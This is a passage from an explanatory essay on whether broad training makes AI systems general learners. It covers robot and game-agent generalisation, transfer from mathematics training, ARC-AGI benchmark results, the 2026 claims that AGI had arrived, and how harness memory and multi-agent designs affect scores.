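Language tasks show a similar pattern. Yizhong Wang and colleagues (2022) trained models to follow instructions for hundreds of tasks, such as classifying a review or rewriting a question, and then tested them on other kinds of task. Results improved by roughly the same amount each time the number of training tasks grew by the same factor, but using more than 64 examples per task added almost nothing. Adding tasks also has diminishing returns. When Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google trained models on up to 1,836 tasks the same year, most of the improvement came from the first 282. They suggested that the later tasks may not have been very different from the earlier ones.

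DeepMind extended the idea to agents that act in a simulated 3D world, XLand (2021). A program generates the world's terrain, objects and goals, such as putting a yellow sphere on a red floor while another player tries to prevent it. Each agent trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks in 4,000 worlds. The agents could then make some progress on hand-made games they had not trained on, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. With half an hour of further training, they also learned some complex new tasks that agents trained from scratch could not learn at all.

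Its successor, AdA (2023), also had to discover hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. AdA gets several attempts at each task and remembers earlier attempts without changing its connection strengths. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players. DeepMind also compared training pools of 200 million and 25 billion tasks, and agents trained with the larger pool did better on tasks they had not trained on.

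AdA is good evidence that broad training can produce efficient learning as well as more skills. But all its tasks took place in one kind of world, with the same physics and similar goals, and its billions of practice steps would count against it under Chollet's definition. Michael Matthews and colleagues at Oxford got similar results in 2024 with Kinetix, which generates tens of millions of small physics puzzles with motors, wheels and joints. Their agent could solve some hand-made puzzles without practice, and it learned others faster than an agent starting from scratch, including some that the other agent failed completely. Outside such experiments, developers now mostly start with a model already trained on a great deal of text and images, rather than a blank network, and then broaden its experience.

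### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A robot that has learned to pour water in one kitchen may fail in the next because the counter is darker or the bottle has a different shape. Fanqi Lin and colleagues studied this in a paper presented in 2025, for which they recorded over 40,000 human demonstrations and ran about 15,000 trials on real robots. They varied the number of places, the number of objects and the number of demonstrations separately. The shortfall from a perfect score in new places fell roughly as a power law,

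shortfall ≈ c × N^(−α)

where N is the number of different places (or objects) in training, and c and α are constants that depend on the task. If α were 0.5, for example, four times as many places would halve the shortfall. More demonstrations in the same place helped only up to a threshold. Once they knew this, the researchers had four people collect varied demonstrations for one afternoon, and the robot then succeeded about 90 percent of the time at two tasks in new places with new objects.

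In 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 on longer jobs, such as putting dishes in sinks and tidying bedrooms. It trained versions of the model on data from 3 to 104 homes and other locations, giving each version the same number of examples. Performance in unfamiliar homes rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations performed close to the level of one trained on data from the test homes.

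About 97.6 percent of the examples in the model's first stage of training had nothing to do with tidying homes. They came from sources such as other types of robot, laboratory tasks, and pictures and text from the web. When the company removed the data from other robots, the model performed considerably worse in new homes. Removing the web data lowered performance mainly when the robot had to find a kind of object it had not handled before.

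Later that year, Simar Kareer and colleagues at the company found that broad training can also determine whether a robot can use a new source of experience. They added videos of people doing household tasks to the training of models whose earlier robot data differed in variety. The videos did not help models with little variety in their earlier data, but after varied training they nearly doubled the robot's performance in situations that only the human videos had shown. This transfer seems to depend on the model representing human hands and robot grippers in similar ways, which it learned to do only after seeing enough scenes, tasks and robots.

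More varied training data doesn't always help, especially if the network is small. Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration, pooled data from 22 types of robot. A small model trained on the pooled data did much better than the methods used by laboratories that had little data. For laboratories with plenty of data, it did no better than a model trained on their data alone, apparently because it was too small to absorb everything. A much larger model trained on the pooled data did better than both of these models.

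By late 2026 a general-purpose model could outperform most AI systems built to control robots on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for the previous version and 29.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says the model can also do robot tasks on which it was never explicitly trained. This looks like transfer on a large scale, but unlike the π0.5 comparison, the score doesn't isolate the effect of broader training, because versions of a commercial model differ in size, training methods and data all at once.

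### Agents in many virtual worlds

Video games let researchers vary an agent's whole environment. In 2024 DeepMind trained SIMA to follow instructions in everyday language, such as "climb the ladder", in nine commercial 3D games. Like a human player, it worked from the image on the screen and used a keyboard and mouse. An agent trained on all nine games did better in each game than an agent trained on that game alone. The nine-game agent also had more data in total, so this comparison does not separate the effect of breadth from that of the amount of data. But when DeepMind left a game out of the training, the resulting agent did nearly as well in that game, on average, as an agent trained only on it, which requires strong transfer from the other games.

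SIMA 2, from November 2025, is built around Google's Gemini language model and roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate. It can follow more complicated instructions and works in games it did not train on, though much less reliably. The gain comes from both practice in virtual worlds and what Gemini had already learned from text and images. NitroGen, which Nvidia and university researchers published soon afterwards, relies more on exposure to many different games. It learned from 40,000 hours of video of people playing more than 1,000 of them. This gave it a useful head start on unfamiliar games, though a smaller one than one might hope. When the researchers trained it further on a new game, it completed up to 52 percent more tasks than a network trained from scratch.

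An earlier DeepMind agent, Gato (2022), had learned 604 tasks, including captioning pictures, stacking blocks and playing many Atari games. This training did not help it learn a new Atari game, Boxing, because the other games looked too different. So training on a variety of games helps when the new game has something in common with them, such as 3D movement or the usual functions of the keys, but training on many games does not guarantee that overlap.

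### Does practice at mathematics and code carry over?

Language models get much of their reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, because developers can automatically check a mathematical answer or run a program. This narrow training could have broad effects if it improved reasoning in general, but results on whether it does are mixed.

Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models given extra training in reasoning. Most improved at mathematics but not much elsewhere, and some got worse at other things. The researchers then trained one model on the same mathematics problems in two ways. The version trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of its other abilities, whereas the version trained by reinforcement learning kept them and improved at several other kinds of task. Reinforcement learning apparently changes a model less than imitation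 does, so the model keeps more of what it learned in pretraining.

In another study the same year, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on 92,000 problems from six fields. Models readily improved at mathematics, code and science when they practised other fields. They improved at logic puzzles, simulating what a program does and reasoning about tables mainly when they practised those skills directly. The researchers think this is because mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining data and the other three are not. If they are right, reinforcement learning mostly helps a model to use what it learned in pretraining.

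Chuxuan Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion. They found large gains on tasks similar to the practice material, but inconsistent gains on other tasks, and sometimes none where the reasoning had a different form. By contrast, in a study called SPIRAL, a small model played a simplified version of poker against itself and improved its scores on mathematics tests, although it had practised no mathematics.

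Some of the apparent transfer from one field to another in results such as SPIRAL's may come from training that makes a model rely more on habits it already had. Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model from the Qwen family at random, and its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did not work with models from other families. The rewards contained no information about mathematics, so the training must have made the model rely more on existing habits, such as reasoning in computer code. SPIRAL also used a Qwen model, as did much of the research on this question.

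### The ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 results

The experiments described so far vary a learner's training. The ARC-AGI puzzles instead provide a fixed test for comparing several years of increasingly broad models. People find these puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private set scored 97 and 98 percent, and that together they solved every task.

From 2019 to 2024, developers improved language models mainly by adding training data and computation, but this barely raised their scores on the first version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, solved about 5 percent of the puzzles when it answered directly. The ARC Prize Foundation explains that a model used this way can only retrieve and blend patterns from its training data. It reported that even the models of March 2026 did poorly without time to reason.

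Two techniques changed the results, and both let the system adapt after it has seen the puzzle. In test-time training, the system makes extra practice examples from the puzzle's few example pairs, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and briefly trains the network on them before it answers. This method reached 53.5 percent in the 2024 competition. In test-time reasoning, the model writes out a possible rule, checks it against the example pairs and tries another if the rule fails. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent this way in December 2024, after training that included most of the public ARC puzzles.

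The table combines these figures with recent ones from ARC Prize's *Results*. The competition entries were scored on a private set and the commercial models on a semi-private one, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of the first competition (program search) | 2020 | about 20 | – |
| GPT-4o, without reasoning | 2024 | about 5 | – |
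| Test-time training | 2024 | 53.5 | – |
| o3 | December 2024 | 75.7 | – |
| NVARC | 2025 | – | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5 | 92.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 93.8 |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5 | 95.8 |

Five years of broader pretraining gave models a great deal of knowledge but little ability to work out a new rule from three examples. That changed when developers gave models a way to use their knowledge on the problem they were solving. This counts against the simplest argument for broad training, that breadth alone produces an efficient learner. Breadth may still have helped, since the reasoning models are the same kind of broadly pretrained network with further training.

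The scores may also partly reflect practice on similar puzzles, which leaves a model little to adapt to. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, a developer could have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and automatically check the solutions. The developer would then train the model on the successful reasoning and repeat the process, possibly for millions of puzzles. The Foundation believes that this has happened, by accident or on purpose, because Google's Gemini 3 wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while solving a puzzle. These are the right colours in ARC's numbering, but the prompt contained only numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

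That detail shows that Gemini 3 had learned from ARC material, which has been on the internet since 2019, but not how much this raised its score. Results from a small network give some idea of what practice alone can do. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters that trained only on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. The network solved about 76 percent of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version. Beam 1.0, which Reflection released in October 2026, scored roughly the same on the semi-private set. On ARC-AGI-2, the small network solved about 17 percent.

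A system can therefore score highly on ARC-AGI-1 with hardly any breadth of training, if its designers adapt the network to the puzzles and train it on enough of them. ARC-AGI-2 seemed to require broader training, but Faisal reports that four teams in the 2026 competition passed 85 percent on its private set with systems that had to run offline. Neither test can now distinguish systems that learn efficiently from those that have had a lot of practice.

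### Is a model's reasoning tied to its knowledge?

In its April 2026 paper, the ARC Prize Foundation finds that reasoning models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check answers during training. The foundation infers that a model's ability to reason is tied to what it knows, but says that people's reasoning is not bound by their knowledge of a subject. If this is correct, training a model on more fields would make it competent in more of them but no better at handling an unfamiliar one.

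The study by Cheng and colleagues supports the first condition, since practice carried over mainly to fields that were common in pretraining. Failures on the ARC-AGI-3 games also fit. In May 2026 the leading models kept mistaking unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout because of a slight resemblance, and then wasted moves by following the wrong rules, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

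But the contrast with people is overstated. Kilov's neurologists did poorly at diagnosing heart cases, and most of Gick and Holyoak's participants failed to apply a story they had just read to a problem about rays. People also reason better about subjects they know. The difference is probably one of degree, and it has shrunk since April. In September, GPT-6 Astra completed almost all the ARC-AGI-3 games with software that preserved its reasoning between moves, and in a comparable run it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels, as ARC Prize reports. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, and it accepts that this is no longer true on this test.

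Whether this refutes the Foundation's claim depends on how unfamiliar the games were. The designers wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. They counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both with less than half the code that two separate programs would need. So knowing the solution to one game should not reveal the solution to the next. But the format had been public since March, and a developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar games.

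Claude Opus 5 raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8 to 30.2 percent in July, but results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, give some reason to suspect that training on similar games may have contributed. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor and only tied with two rivals. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks these results are consistent with training on data from the same genre, though his test cannot identify what data Anthropic used.

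An AI system can also do well on static puzzles but poorly on games. Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October, scores 89 percent on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but 0.42 percent on the games in ARC-AGI-3. A general ability to find rules in unfamiliar material should have helped with both.

These results are consistent with a weaker version of the claim. Current models can work out rules that appear nowhere in their training, at least when the situation is small and orderly and gives clear feedback. They do this best in the kinds of situation they have practiced. The successes of 2026 in mathematics don't settle the question, because mathematics meets both of the Foundation's conditions. It is well represented in training data, and a computer can check a proof. A more decisive test would use a type of problem invented after a model's training had ended and kept secret until the test.

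### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. This definition concerns what a system can do, not how efficiently it learns.

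The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's results with the many tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game. It notes that no test is generally accepted. The table shows some of the results the society collected and which half of general intelligence each is relevant to.

| Test | What the system has to do | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Relevant to |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6 | Competence in one field |
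| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6 | Wide competence |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete realistic office tasks | 59.3 | Wide competence |
| AutomationBench | Automate a workflow with many steps | 41.4 | Wide competence |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Work out the rules of unfamiliar games | 62.7 or 99.9, depending on the harness | Efficient learning |

The scores are highest where answers are easy to check and lowest where the work resembles an ordinary job, roughly as expected from the ARC Prize Foundation's two conditions. The tests differ in difficulty, so this order is only suggestive. Some proposed tests had no direct result. One is the Coffee Test, associated with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an ordinary house and make coffee. For the imitation game, the AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

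It also distinguishes what the field has achieved from what a single system can do. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. If one system proves theorems, another drives cars and a third folds laundry, the field has become more competent, but no single system has all three abilities. A network that combined these systems might count as general intelligence under the patchwork view, but Huang and Brockman were talking about one model.

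Gary Marcus judged Astra by ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. A system should pass at least eight, and Marcus estimated that Astra might pass one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh to writing a book of Pulitzer standard. Hardly anyone can write such a book, so the list tests for more than ordinary human competence. *A Definition of AGI* uses the more modest standard of a well-educated adult. It gives ten broad mental abilities equal weight, so that excellence in mathematics cannot make up for a poor memory. In 2025 it put GPT-5 at 57 percent, with zero for storing long-term memories.

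Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, makes a narrower claim in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. In one of his tests, it turned a small keyboard into a game console at the first attempt without public instructions, but he still found areas where it fell well behind people. His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, and so, as he says, most actual jobs.

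ARC Prize says it does not regard Astra as AGI because the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and clear goals. The computer scientist Toby Walsh says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that the test measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency but leaves out many other aspects of intelligence. ARC Prize's own definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire. Astra has reached human efficiency on these games, but they take minutes, while most human skills take weeks or years to acquire.

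### Real work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, tested whether AI models that do well on a wide range of benchmarks can also do its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons why they might not. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models for them, and benchmark makers often base the difficulty on what earlier AI could do instead of what people can do. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its regular work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather the background information and use the tools themselves, and Epoch judged the results by the standard it applies to its staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. In February,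 an Epoch researcher had tried to hand his own tasks over to AI, and it failed all of them.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November, none of six newer models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65, although they scored almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and miss the most important findings, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

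The result is evidence that Fable 5.2 does not meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires a system to outperform people at most valuable work, although 11 tasks from one small organisation are a tiny sample of an economy. It is weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 falls short of a well-educated adult, because Epoch's staff are specialists and a well-educated adult from another profession might do worse than the model on the first day. That person could probably do the job after a few months of corrections from colleagues, but a test of single assignments does not measure learning on the job.

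## What designed structure adds to a broadly trained model

A language model needs software to keep last week's corrections, which a new employee would remember without help. Some failures attributed to models may therefore come from the structure around them. Researchers can test this by running the same model with different structures and comparing the scores, as with the difference D proposed earlier. They have done this more on the ARC-AGI-3 games than almost anywhere else. General ways of remembering have helped a great deal there, but tools made in advance have helped much less on games their makers had not seen.

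### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

The ARC Prize Foundation scores each level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the system's number and squaring the result, so a system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores only 1 percent. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline is the action count of the upper-median player among those who finished the level, such as the third best of five. A system that beats the baseline can score up to 115 percent on a level, but skipping hard levels still limits its score for the game.

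Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is

(1×1 + 2×1 + 3×1 + 4×0.25 + 5×0) / 15 = 7/15, or 47 percent

Forgetting how a game works lowers a system's score under this rule, because the system uses extra actions to rediscover it. The system may also never finish the later levels, which combine what the earlier ones taught. The rule makes moderate scores look worse than they are. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

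At launch, the leading models scored below 1 percent on the semi-private games. The April 2026 version of the Foundation's paper gives 0.50 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20 for GPT-5.4 and 0.10 for Grok 4.20. The models had no tools and were told only that they were playing a game, should try to win, and would see their own replies again on the next turn.

### The Duke harness on unseen games

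Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses, using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). A team at Duke University built one that let the model write Python code to search its record of earlier moves. The Foundation then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers could not see at the time. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent without a harness and 97.1 percent with Duke's. On another game, BP35, it scored 0 percent with or without the harness.

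The Foundation concludes that the performance of such harnesses on seen games does not carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* likewise says that Opus 4.6 succeeded on a "known" environment and failed on an unfamiliar one. But the "known" environment, TR87, is not one of the three games the researchers worked with. By the paper's account, both games were new to the harness, so the structure transferred to one unseen game and failed to help on another.

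Two further results suggest that TR87 was not a fluke. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores, lists the Duke agent at 50.2 percent on the 25 public games. Each game is worth 4 points of the average, so the original three can account for at most 12, and at least 38 must have come from other games. (The leaderboard does not say whether the team adjusted the agent after seeing them.)

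BP35 was also within reach of this kind of harness. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Duke team's later version, which averaged 97.4 percent on the same 25 games with the stronger model Claude Fable 5, counting the better run for any game run twice. A zero on BP35 would have limited the average to at most 96 percent. Opus 4.6 probably failed on that game because it could not use the harness well, although the later agent may also have had more moves.

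### Tools that people make in advance

The ARC-AGI-3 competition tests entries on private games, which makes it hard to tailor a harness to them. In July 2026 ARC Prize announced that Tufa Labs had won first place in its first milestone prize. The winning entry used a small open model, Qwen 3.6, that played by writing and running Python. The team found that the model did better when it improvised than when it was given hand-crafted tools. They attributed their gains to better underlying models and to letting the model see the board as a picture as well as text.

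The third-placed entry, forge, could generate several possible actions and have an arbiter score them and choose one. This process is close to the loop of proposal, evaluation and selection in CoALA, the framework for language agents described earlier. Forge could also require safe or reversible moves when the model was unsure. All these features were switched off in forge's best run.

A tool made in advance contains a guess about the games. The second-placed entry, Reki, had rules for exploratory clicks that favoured small, button-like shapes in rare colours. These rules make sense if the game has buttons, but they waste moves if the player has to click on the large grey background. A capable model can look at the board and form a better guess, unless the tool interferes.

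These are competitors' reports about small models, not controlled experiments, and Tufa Labs already had a view on the subject. In an interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, a podcast it sponsors, the team cited the Bitter Lesson to argue against hand-built harnesses. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the final ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 percent.

Entries on the community leaderboard suggest that general tools do not guarantee success either. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness that ARC Prize adapted to the games, had memory and could run code but scored only 5.2 percent. DreamTeam, in which six agents with fixed roles shared their files, scored 38.1 percent at a cost of $18,000. ARC Prize also built as much human knowledge as it could into a harness of its own, which scored 95.3 percent. Because that harness relied on people's knowledge of the games, its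 score does not measure how well the system would play new ones. The entries did not all use the same model, so their scores do not isolate the effect of the harness.

### What a model loses between moves

By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished the game Pokémon FireRed, but it scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI examined its attempts and found that much of the trouble came from the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes beside them.

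Suppose a player steps on a blue tile and a door opens. The player has ruled out two other explanations for why it opened and plans to use the tile again on the way back. The record of moves contains the step and the open door, but not the rejected explanations or the plan. A model that has only this record must interpret the game again on every turn.

The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A board has 64 × 64 cells and so takes up at least 4,096 characters. The model could therefore see at most about 42 boards, which may be too few for one long level.

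OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the system summarises a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3 percent on the public games, up from 13.3 percent, and produced about a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains any information about the games, and OpenAI already used both in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent.

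ARC Prize made a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra in September. Its standard harness keeps visible notes. The other harness adds a "provider adapter" that preserves the hidden reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations. The headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent come from different levels of reasoning effort, so the table gives scores for both harnesses at every level.

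| Reasoning effort | Visible notes only (%) | Reasoning preserved and compacted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

At maximum effort, the same model gained 36 points. More reasoning generally helped when Astra had only its notes, but made hardly any difference when the adapter kept the earlier work. In the standard harness, Astra may have used much of the extra reasoning to reconstruct what it had already worked out. On games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter.

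The bottom row is harder to explain because the score rose by more than 61 points even with reasoning set to "none", when there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. Compaction or a fuller record of the conversation may account for much of the gain. ARC Prize changed these together, so its figures don't show how much each contributed.

Astra took careful notes, inventing a compact shorthand for each game. One entry, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", gave the player's position, load and direction. But even careful notes require choosing what to record before it is clear what will matter later.

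This is a likely reason general memory helped so much when people's game-specific tools did not. A general memory doesn't depend on whether a game has buttons, mazes or enemies. The model interprets the game, and the memory stores what it works out. Memory is also especially useful in these games because each level builds on the last. It would add much less to a test of unconnected questions.

OpenAI trains its models to work with retained reasoning, which the official harness had removed. Part of the gain therefore comes from restoring the conditions the models were trained for, and a model trained to rely on visible notes might have gained less. Chollet has long opposed harnesses made for the benchmark, but he distinguishes them from general settings that a provider offers for every task. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts that companies may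 use different settings if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

The gap persisted in the next models. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard harness and 100 percent with a provider adapter, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have scored higher with the adapter, so its smaller gap does not mean that memory matters less to it.

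### A complete record and the code to search it

PRO-LONG lets a model draw on more of its history than a summary can hold. After every move, the software adds the action, the model's plan and the resulting board to a file, and deletes nothing. The model searches this file with ordinary programming tools. For example, it can look up every move that changed the score, or compare all the boards where a particular switch was on. Soar also stores a snapshot after each decision, but its architecture fixes how the agent retrieves one. In PRO-LONG, the designers decide only what to store, and the model writes its own searches.

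Fox and colleagues tested the same programming agent with and without the log. The log raised scores on the public games by an average of 18 points across three models. They also took tools away from GPT-5.5 to see which ones made the log useful.

| Log | Tools | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | All | 24.0 |
| Yes | Reading files only | 23.1 |
| Yes | Reading and text search | 27.2 |
| Yes | Reading, text search and Python | 38.3 |
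| Yes | All, including writing and editing files | 41.2 |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than one with every tool and no log. The large gain came from combining the log with the tools, another case of components that make each other more useful. Note-taking added little once the model had the full log. When the researchers erased the model's files after every turn, its score fell by half a point with the log and by about four points without it.

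The effect also depended on the game. The log made little difference in games where the current board shows nearly everything the player needs. But in m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent on all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2 percent without it. With the log, the model wrote a small simulation of the game and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves.

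The same team tested whether the record helps across separate attempts. In NetHack, a very difficult dungeon game, a character's death ends the game permanently. The agent got five attempts at the same dungeon and kept its log between attempts. With GPT-5.6, the log made only a modest difference on the first attempt, but after five attempts the average best score was 24.5 percent with the log and 13.5 percent without it. The agent had learned from its earlier deaths without any change to its connection strengths. Because the dungeon stayed the same, some of what it learned was specific to that dungeon rather than general skill at NetHack.

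When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote its own tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes. It added a second for combat when it met the guards, a third to predict moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Game-specific structure of this kind had hurt Tufa Labs' model, but Astra wrote its structure after seeing the game and could revise it when it was wrong.

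Telling a model to work this way can still help. WorldModeler, a rival harness, has about 600 lines of instructions telling the model to write and maintain a simulation of each game. With GPT-5.5, it scored 45.1 percent, while PRO-LONG, with about 30 lines of instructions, scored 41.2 percent. WorldModeler used 5.8 times as many tokens, and the difference in score is about as large as the uncertainty in PRO-LONG's result. WorldModeler also let the model see images, so the longer instructions may not explain the difference.

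### Teams of agents

Designers can also divide the work among several copies of a model. In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT published *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. They kept the tools, prompts and token budgets as similar as possible. Depending on the team, the agents worked independently, consulted one another, reported to a coordinator, or combined these arrangements.

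The results depended on the task. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score by 81 percent, from about 35 to 63 percent. This supports Tomašev and colleagues' use of a financial report as an example of patchwork AGI. In web research, agents that consulted one another did about 9 percent better than a single agent, while independent agents did much worse. Teams made little difference on routine office tasks.

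On a planning task from Minecraft, every type of team did worse than a single agent, by 39 to 70 percent. The task is to make a series of objects, and each step uses up materials that later steps may need. If one agent turns the last planks into sticks, another agent's plan for a table no longer works. The agents have to keep telling one another what has changed, and on a fixed budget each message leaves less for planning.

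Team structure also affects how errors spread. Kim and colleagues estimated that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of about 17, compared with about four for teams with a coordinator that could catch some of them. Teams brought little benefit, or did harm, once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of a task. That threshold comes from 2025 models and tasks and may not hold for later ones, but it suggests that teams often add less as models improve. The memory in ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, still brought large gains to the strongest models.

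An ARC-AGI-3 comparison fits this pattern. Symbolica's Arcgentica has a coordinator and four specialists that explore the game, form theories, test them and carry out the solution. It scored 39.0 percent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.6, while PRO-LONG's single agent scored 42.4 percent with the same model. Exploring a game and understanding it depend on each other, so separating them has no obvious advantage.

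### Modular and end-to-end driving

The choice between designed parts and a single trained system has a longer history in self-driving cars. In 2016 Nvidia demonstrated a car that used one neural network in place of the usual separate parts for detection, prediction and planning. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis compared it unfavourably with Waymo's more modular cars in *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*. Nvidia's car could only stay in its lane and typically needed a human to intervene after a few hours, whereas Waymo's cars could travel from one place to another and drove for thousands of hours between interventions.

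This compared two companies' products more than two designs. Waymo had been working on the problem for years and equipped its cars with laser sensors and detailed maps, while Nvidia's network was an early experiment. End-to-end systems have since improved a lot. In 2024 Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in its driving software with neural networks trained on video, and in June 2025 it began carrying paying passengers in Austin, at first with an employee in the car. By then, Waymo's cars had driven almost 100 million miles without a human driver.

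The two designs have also become more similar. In 2023 Yihan Hu and colleagues published UniAD, a driving network with separate parts for detecting objects, mapping the road, predicting movement and planning. They trained all the parts together to improve the final plan. On recorded drives, the planned paths led to fewer collisions than those of a version without the intermediate tasks. So a designer can specify what the parts do and still let them adapt to one another, which avoids much of the disadvantage of separate training. However, recorded drives are a weak test because the other cars cannot react to the plan.

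Waymo described a similar compromise in December 2025. Its system consists of large networks that can all be trained together, but they also produce an explicit list of nearby objects and a description of the road. A separate safety layer uses both to check the proposed path. In January 2026 Nvidia presented a system for Mercedes-Benz in which an end-to-end network drives while a more conventional system runs alongside it as a safeguard.

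By 2026, the main argument for explicit parts in self-driving cars was that they made faults easier to find and fix, no longer that a trained network could not drive without them. Engineers who know that the car failed to detect a cyclist can fix that fault and test the repair, but they can learn little from a wrong steering angle alone. No public experiment has compared designs with and without these parts using the same sensors, data and roads, so it is unclear how much the parts contribute to safety. Driving is also a single skill, so success at it is better evidence of reliability than of generality.

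### How much of a harness moves into the model

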